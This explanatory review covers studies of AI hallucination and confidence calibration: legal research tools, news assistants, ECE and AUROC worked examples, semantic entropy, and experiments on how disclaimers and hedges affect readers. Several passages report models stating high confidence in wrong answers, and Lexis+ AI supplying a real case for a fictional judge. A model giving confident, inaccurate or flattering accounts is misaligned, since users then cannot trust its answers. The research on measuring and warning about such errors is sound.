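The researchers graded every answer by hand. They graded an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. A fourth person, working separately from the three original graders, checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the grades.

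| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it gave more incomplete answers. Its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced more than twice as often, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the others. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. When the researchers counted only direct answers, however, the two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw, were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

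The tools also tended to fail at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents and then misread them, which better search would not have prevented. In one answer, it attributed a policy on digital property to a court, when the policy had been announced by the defendant, the maker of the game Second Life. The percentages are estimates, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which extracts the model received.

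Answer length probably affected the error rates too. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so a Westlaw answer contained more claims that could be wrong.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true in the sense that the links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by another judge.

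The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported objections from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Thomson Reuters argued that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on guides and checklists, for a purpose it was not designed for. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI since the tests.

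Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the revised study in June found that Westlaw had the highest overall error rate of the three tools. Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on questions customers typically ask, and argued that the study had included types of question they rarely ask. The company did not publish those tests with its reply, so outsiders could not check the figure.

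The objection is still partly valid, because Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and do not present the results as everyday error rates. But the tools also hallucinated often on the general research questions, so unusual questions cannot fully explain the errors.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) kept the range of 17% to 33% in the final journal version of their study. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still recommended the study to lawyers in April 2026, when the figures were two years old. The figures are also weak evidence about tools built on GPT-3.5 or Llama, since Westlaw's tool appears to have used GPT-4.

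### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest recent test of general-purpose assistants, examined their answers to questions about current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, conducted the study with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the study covered 2,709 responses, all from free consumer versions.

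*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. This figure includes problems with sources, so it is not a rate of false answers. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31% of responses, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. A response could have both.

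Sourcing problems also account for most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its responses. According to ASIS International, 72% of its responses had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. A companion guide from BBC/EBU lists types of sourcing failure, including invented links and claims credited to the wrong outlet. An assistant can therefore report the news correctly but send readers to a page that does not support the report or does not exist.

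The results may be improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of responses to questions about BBC news had significant problems. ASIS International gives the comparable figure in the later EBU study as 37%. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for readers and they want regulators to act, but the lower figure suggests the assessors were willing to record progress.

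The study published rates for products rather than named models, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the search. It has no rate for Llama because the four assistants did not include Meta AI, which still ran on Llama in 2025. Its ChatGPT results describe a much later product than the GPT-3.5 version of 2022.

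## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Looking up documents does not remove every error, so a useful tool would also show users which answers to doubt. It could do this if the model's confidence were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Whether it is lower depends partly on what counts as confidence.

### Three signals that can disagree

A language model's output can carry at least three signals of confidence:

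- Token probability: the probability that the model computed for the tokens in its answer.
- Stated confidence: the number or phrase that the model produces when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right.
- Tone: how certain the prose sounds, including hedges such as "I think".

Token probabilities reflect wording as well as truth. If a model gives a 45% probability to "Canberra" and 45% to "It's Canberra", neither reply reaches 50%, although the two give the same answer and total 90%. A false sentence can also get a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits the words before it.

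A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, by predicting tokens. Ordinary generation does not copy that number from the token probabilities. Tone also comes from training, so a model can assert something flatly and then, when asked, put its confidence at 60%. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that false content from reasoning models can seem more credible because it is well structured and coherent.

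Most users see a model's text but not its token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have accurate token probabilities and still state its confidence badly, or the reverse. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to token probabilities or stated confidence.

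### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

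ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.14. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. With all 100 answers in one group, average confidence is 76%, accuracy is 64% and the ECE falls to 0.12, because the slight underconfidence in the last row offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

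Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 64 right, and gives 64% confidence to every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the 36 wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

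The model in the table has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which make 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 897 pairs and ties in 840. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (897 + 420)/2,304, or 0.57. The model that always gives 64% confidence scores 0.5.

Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but nobody could have used its confidence to find the mistakes.

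### Stated confidence in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Xiong and colleagues asked several models to answer questions from eight datasets and give a confidence level for each answer. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B.

| Dataset | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, Llama 2 | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Simpler arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
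| Dates | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Counting objects | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Linking facts (StrategyQA) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sports | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Professional law | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Business ethics | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about certainty. Because the confidence levels vary so little, a model's ECE depends mainly on how many questions it gets right. GPT-3.5's lower average ECE therefore doesn't mean that it was better at recognising its own mistakes, and its average AUROC was slightly lower than Llama 2's.

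Agreement among several answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times, reasoning step by step, and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. Across five of the datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.56 for stated confidence to 0.73 for agreement. The largest gain was in school mathematics, where it rose from 0.55 to 0.93. In law it reached only 0.66.

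Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) judged stated confidence more favourably in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared three sources of confidence: the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, a probability stated with a single guess, and the highest of the probabilities stated for four guesses.

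| ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreement of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, agreement of ten answers | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, one guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

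Asking for four guesses probably helps because the model has to produce alternatives before it assigns a probability. (These figures may not be directly comparable with the previous table, because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared gaps.)

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since Xiong and colleagues preferred to measure confidence by agreement between answers and Tian and colleagues preferred the probabilities a model states. The subject matter partly explains the difference. Arithmetic errors tend to vary between attempts, so comparing answers exposes them, but a model can repeat a popular misconception on every attempt. Confidence estimates based on agreement were also too high in the legal tests by Dahl and colleagues.

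Which method does better also depends on the measure. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, asking GPT-3.5 once for several guesses with probabilities gave an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among five answers. Agreement did better only on AUROC. Tian and colleagues did not report AUROC, but they did measure how accurate the remaining answers are as a tool discards the least confident ones. On that measure, Llama 2's stated probabilities did worse than agreement on trivia and science questions, even though their ECE was lower.

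The studies also differ on step-by-step reasoning. Tian and colleagues found that it did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that it lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but mainly because accuracy rose closer to stated confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%.

### How tuning can damage calibration

Pretraining encourages accurate probabilities. If 60% of the training text continues a passage with A and 40% with B, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Training on human ratings instead encourages the model to produce whichever answer most raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, and the model produces A with probability q. The average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. If nothing restrains this training, the model will learn to produce A almost always, even though only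 60% of raters prefer it.

The reward can also favour confident language directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the loss of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) in six open-weight models. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the four options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's.

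| Llama 3.1 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 63% | 0.066 |
| 8B, tuned, without chat format | 69% | 0.118 |
| 8B, tuned, with chat format | 69% | 0.167 |
| 70B, base | 74% | 0.057 |
| 70B, tuned, without chat format | 79% | 0.080 |
| 70B, tuned, with chat format | 79% | 0.109 |

Tuning made both models more accurate but less well calibrated. The chat format, which is how most people use models, increased the calibration error further.

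The models' stated confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When the researchers placed an answer in the model's part of the conversation instead of the user's, stated confidence rose by an average of 8 percentage points for the 8B model but only 1.5 for the 70B model. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence level, although the benefit varies a lot between models. The researchers tested all four options for each question, including ones a model would not have chosen, so the effect could differ for answers it generates itself.

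Studies disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then did little further harm. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that models' stated confidence was more inflated after reinforcement learning. Both could be right if reinforcement learning changes the confidence a model states more than it changes the model's probabilities.

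### Semantic entropy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are remarkably well calibrated when researchers group sampled answers by meaning instead of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had already used such groups to look for errors in tuned models. Their method has three steps:

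1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread.

Semantic entropy is SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. A simpler version uses the share of answers with each meaning as P(c) and works about as well. If six of ten answers share one meaning, three share another and one stands alone, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. For ten answers, it ranges from zero when all agree to 2.30 when all differ.

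When asked what the STARD10 protein does, Llama 2 70B chat described a different function each time, so the entropy was high. It consistently named Portugal as the home of fado music, so the entropy was low. The grouping can also cause false alarms. Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated these as different meanings.

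Farquhar and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 chat and three other models on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, and the averages for the model families, including Llama, ranged from 0.78 to 0.81. Entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.69, asking the model whether its own answer is true averaged 0.70, and a trained classifier that uses the model's internal activity scored 0.69.

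An AUROC of 0.79 still means that, in about a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer is scored as more reliable. The method targets confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts, so it misses false answers that the model repeats consistently. If Llama 2 gives the same misconception ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. The method can also miss systematic reasoning errors for the same reason. In the Alice puzzle, the most frequent answer was often wrong.

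Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

The computation required is another obstacle, since every question needs ten extra answers and many comparisons. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a successor that needs less computation, called semantic entropy probes. These estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity, so they suit companies that run Llama themselves.

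### Newer models

Research on reasoning models seems at first to conflict. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same foundations. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for instance, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the ordinary GLM-4, and its AUROC was 0.78 instead of 0.68. Their accuracy was almost the same. (The paper prints identical results for two of the reasoning models, probably a copying error, so the exact count may be off.)

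Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made them more overconfident. A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than an ordinary one.

The effect of longer reasoning is less settled. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that it increased overconfidence. But in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had its worst Brier score, 0.141, at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

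One benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was also one of the newest.

*Certainty robustness* (2026) reports a negative calibration score for Llama 4 Scout, which it interprets as systematic overconfidence in wrong answers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had positive scores. The scores appear to be totals over many questions, so Llama's low accuracy may account for some of the difference.

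Leading models can still be badly overconfident on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average stated probability was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.51. Its estimates were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70.

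Models can also be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on questions about charts. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time with an average stated confidence of 89%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time with an average of 98%. On a harder task, searching financial documents, Sánchez describes the models as stating the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez works for a company in this field, and the document task has only 41 questions.

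An answer given with low confidence by one model can therefore be more likely to be correct than an answer given with high confidence by another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when asked who wrote anonymous texts, was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more.

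Further training can help, but a lower ECE can be misleading. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small reasoning model with a reward for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise because the model still used only a few high confidence values. Both measures improved when the model was shown examples across the whole range of confidence before this training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that, after training, a model gave low confidence for most of its errors.

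### What a tool could show

Tool makers cannot rely on model developers to publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3, and found none. Tool makers therefore have to test the finished product on questions like those their users ask, and repeat the test when the model changes.

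With such a test, the tool can replace the model's stated confidence with measured accuracy. In the worked example, when the model states 90%, the tool would show 70%, because that is how often those answers were right. Tian and colleagues tried a version of this in which models chose phrases such as "almost certain". They gave each phrase the accuracy measured on separate questions, instead of the probability that people usually attach to it. On TruthfulQA, this cut ECE from 0.31 to 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.38 to 0.05 for Llama 2, but it barely changed how well the phrases separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

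A tool can give a different kind of warning by sampling several answers to the same question. If the question has one right answer and the model's answers conflict, the tool can truthfully tell the user so. Even if the answers agree, the tool should not label them "verified".

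## How readers respond to errors and warnings

A warning about errors can make people trust all of a tool's answers less, including the true ones. Or it can make people better at telling true answers from false ones, which researchers call better discrimination.

Suppose readers believe 80% of a tool's true answers and 60% of its false ones, and the tool is right 90% of the time. If a warning lowers both belief rates by 20 percentage points, then out of every 100 answers, readers will reject 18 more true ones and only 2 more false ones. If the warning lowers only their belief in false answers, they will reject the same 2 false answers without rejecting any more true ones.

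In experiments, notices beside each answer and first-person expressions of doubt within answers have helped readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Permanent notices and highlighted passages have had mixed results.

### How often people miss errors

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked each answer against the accepted human answer and other sources, such as official documentation. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers. The rate was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed.

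Conceptual errors appeared in 54% of the flawed answers, factual errors in 36%, code errors in 28% and misused terms in 12%. Many answers contained more than one kind. A conceptual error here means that ChatGPT misunderstood the question. For example, when asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, it described the benefits of encapsulation, a related idea. Conceptual errors therefore differ from reasoning errors, though some of the code errors were failures of reasoning. One program contained a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10.

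The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to a sample of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one. Although they could run the code and search the web, they overlooked the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. Those who said they knew a topic well did not do significantly better. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations had persuaded them.

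The 39% is a rough estimate because it comes from only twelve people and eight questions. The rate may be higher in everyday use, since the participants were looking for errors and had a second answer for comparison. At the time, ChatGPT's interface showed a one-line warning about inaccurate information. Kabir and colleagues call this warning insufficient, but their study did not test it.

### A notice beside each answer

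Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning of this kind in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA: a true one, a slightly false one and a badly false one. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet and the badly false one was neon green.

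In January 2024, 419 adults in the United States each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. For 212 of them, every answer came with the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Average accuracy rating | True | Slightly false | Badly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| With the notice | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

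The notice, which appeared beside every answer, lowered ratings of both slightly and badly false answers and left ratings of true answers essentially unchanged, so it helped readers tell true answers from false ones. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings of slightly false answers and 2% for badly false ones. By the researchers' count, readers recognised 32% of the slightly false answers with the notice and 25% without it. For badly false answers, the figures were 57% and 48%.

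The notice also made people click "dislike" more often on false answers, but it did not significantly change how often they clicked "like" or "share".

Warnings might help less in a real tool, because two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false and participants had no task except to judge them. Nahar and colleagues also point out that their participants were fairly well educated and used to technology, so they may have been better than most people at acting on a warning. A warning can make readers who know nothing about a subject more suspicious without making them any better at finding the error.

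### Answers that admit doubt

A tool can also put the warning in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI, and three groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

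One of these three groups saw the assistant's answers with no sign of doubt. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

Participants without AI got 74% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw the assistant's answers without hedges. The assistant's correct answers raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but its wrong answers lowered it from 65% to 33%. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

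The next table shows how a hedge on a particular answer affected the share of participants who got that question right.

| Participants' accuracy | Assistant right, no hedge | Assistant right, hedge | Assistant wrong, no hedge | Assistant wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

First-person hedges lowered participants' accuracy by 3 points when the assistant was right and raised it by 8 when it was wrong. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both cases, a 12-point drop and a 15-point gain, so much of their effect was general distrust of the assistant. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so these figures are weaker evidence than the overall accuracy rates.

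Kim and colleagues placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so a hedge gave readers no information about accuracy. First-person hedges still helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, probably by prompting them to check. When an answer opened with one, 34% of participants said they had done their own web search, compared with 23% when it did not. Participants may also have become more cautious about other answers. When the assistant was wrong and did not hedge, participants' accuracy was 44% in the group that saw first-person hedges elsewhere and 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

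First-person hedges, the more effective wording, have a commercial drawback because people who saw them were less willing to use the assistant. Their willingness was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges. Impersonal hedges did not lower this score.

Small differences in phrasing can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's".

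### What models know and what readers think they know

Hedges should work better if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first measured how much information about accuracy fails to reach the reader. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

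The researchers then compared how well these estimates and the models' own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AUROC | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although each model's probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it.

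Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, the researchers compared long explanations from GPT-3.5 (a median of 115 words), short ones (34 words), and a version that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version). *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar result from an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but providing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

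The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded, from "I am not sure" through "somewhat sure" to "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, to simulate a tool whose wording reflects its confidence. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models.

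The simulated tool did not help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but most lacked the knowledge to correct it, so they scored 51% across the GPT-3.5 experiments, almost the same as the model's 52%. In the medical experiment, where people could look things up, first-person hedges raised accuracy. A well-placed warning may therefore be of limited use to people who have no practical way to check the answer.

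The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Readers would probably overestimate a model's accuracy by less on easier questions.

### Standing notices and highlighted passages

Many tools rely on a permanent line of small print such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a notice of this type with two other designs. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged. Each of the others saw one of three versions:

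- Standing notice: a fixed message encouraged them to verify the advice.
- Highlighting: colour marked the words the model was least certain of.
- Implicit answer: the advice supplied the reasoning but left participants to work out the answer.

The designs reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the standing notice made participants better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting changed behaviour least and gave participants a worse impression of the advice. Implicit answers took significantly longer to use. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

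Highlighting may have helped so little because it marked words by their token probabilities, which depend on how a claim is worded as well as whether it is true. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting reduced reliance on wrong answers in information searches. Highlighting may therefore work better when it marks the words that matter, such as a number or a name.

Highlighting could also give false reassurance about the rest of an answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked, though it did not test this on readers. Like semantic entropy, the method misses false claims that a model repeats every time, so an interface would leave them unmarked.

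*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, the familiar notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to a claim's source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

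The difference in tasks may explain why a general notice worked for Nahar and colleagues' participants but not for the medical students. Nahar's participants were judging whether each answer was true, while the students were trying to reach a diagnosis. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people busy with a task seldom stop to assess the truth of what they read. More specific information looks more promising. In an experiment described in the review, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

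In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested where to place a notice by asking 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. The notice was absent, in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Its position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, because people who saw no notice still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version. Some participants took the notice as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The study did not compare true paragraphs with false ones, so it cannot show whether any version helped people tell them apart.

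Todkar suggests that people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. This is plausible, but Todkar did not test it, and no published experiment seems to have tracked how users respond to a chatbot's warning over weeks or months. The measured benefits of warnings all come from single sessions. In Nahar's experiment, half the participants finished in under 16 minutes.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

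Models sometimes add their own warnings, such as a statement that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted these disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online. The researchers asked every model each question three times between February and April 2025, and grouped the models by release year. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

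These averages are consistent with the rates the paper gives for individual models, but they do not follow the same models over time. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57% of its answers.

The researchers also report that the share of medical image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure does not match their results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. A simple average across all four models is about 10%, so the rate still fell, but by much less.

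The result also depends on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues required an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both disclaimers and referrals, and found at least one of them in 99% of responses.

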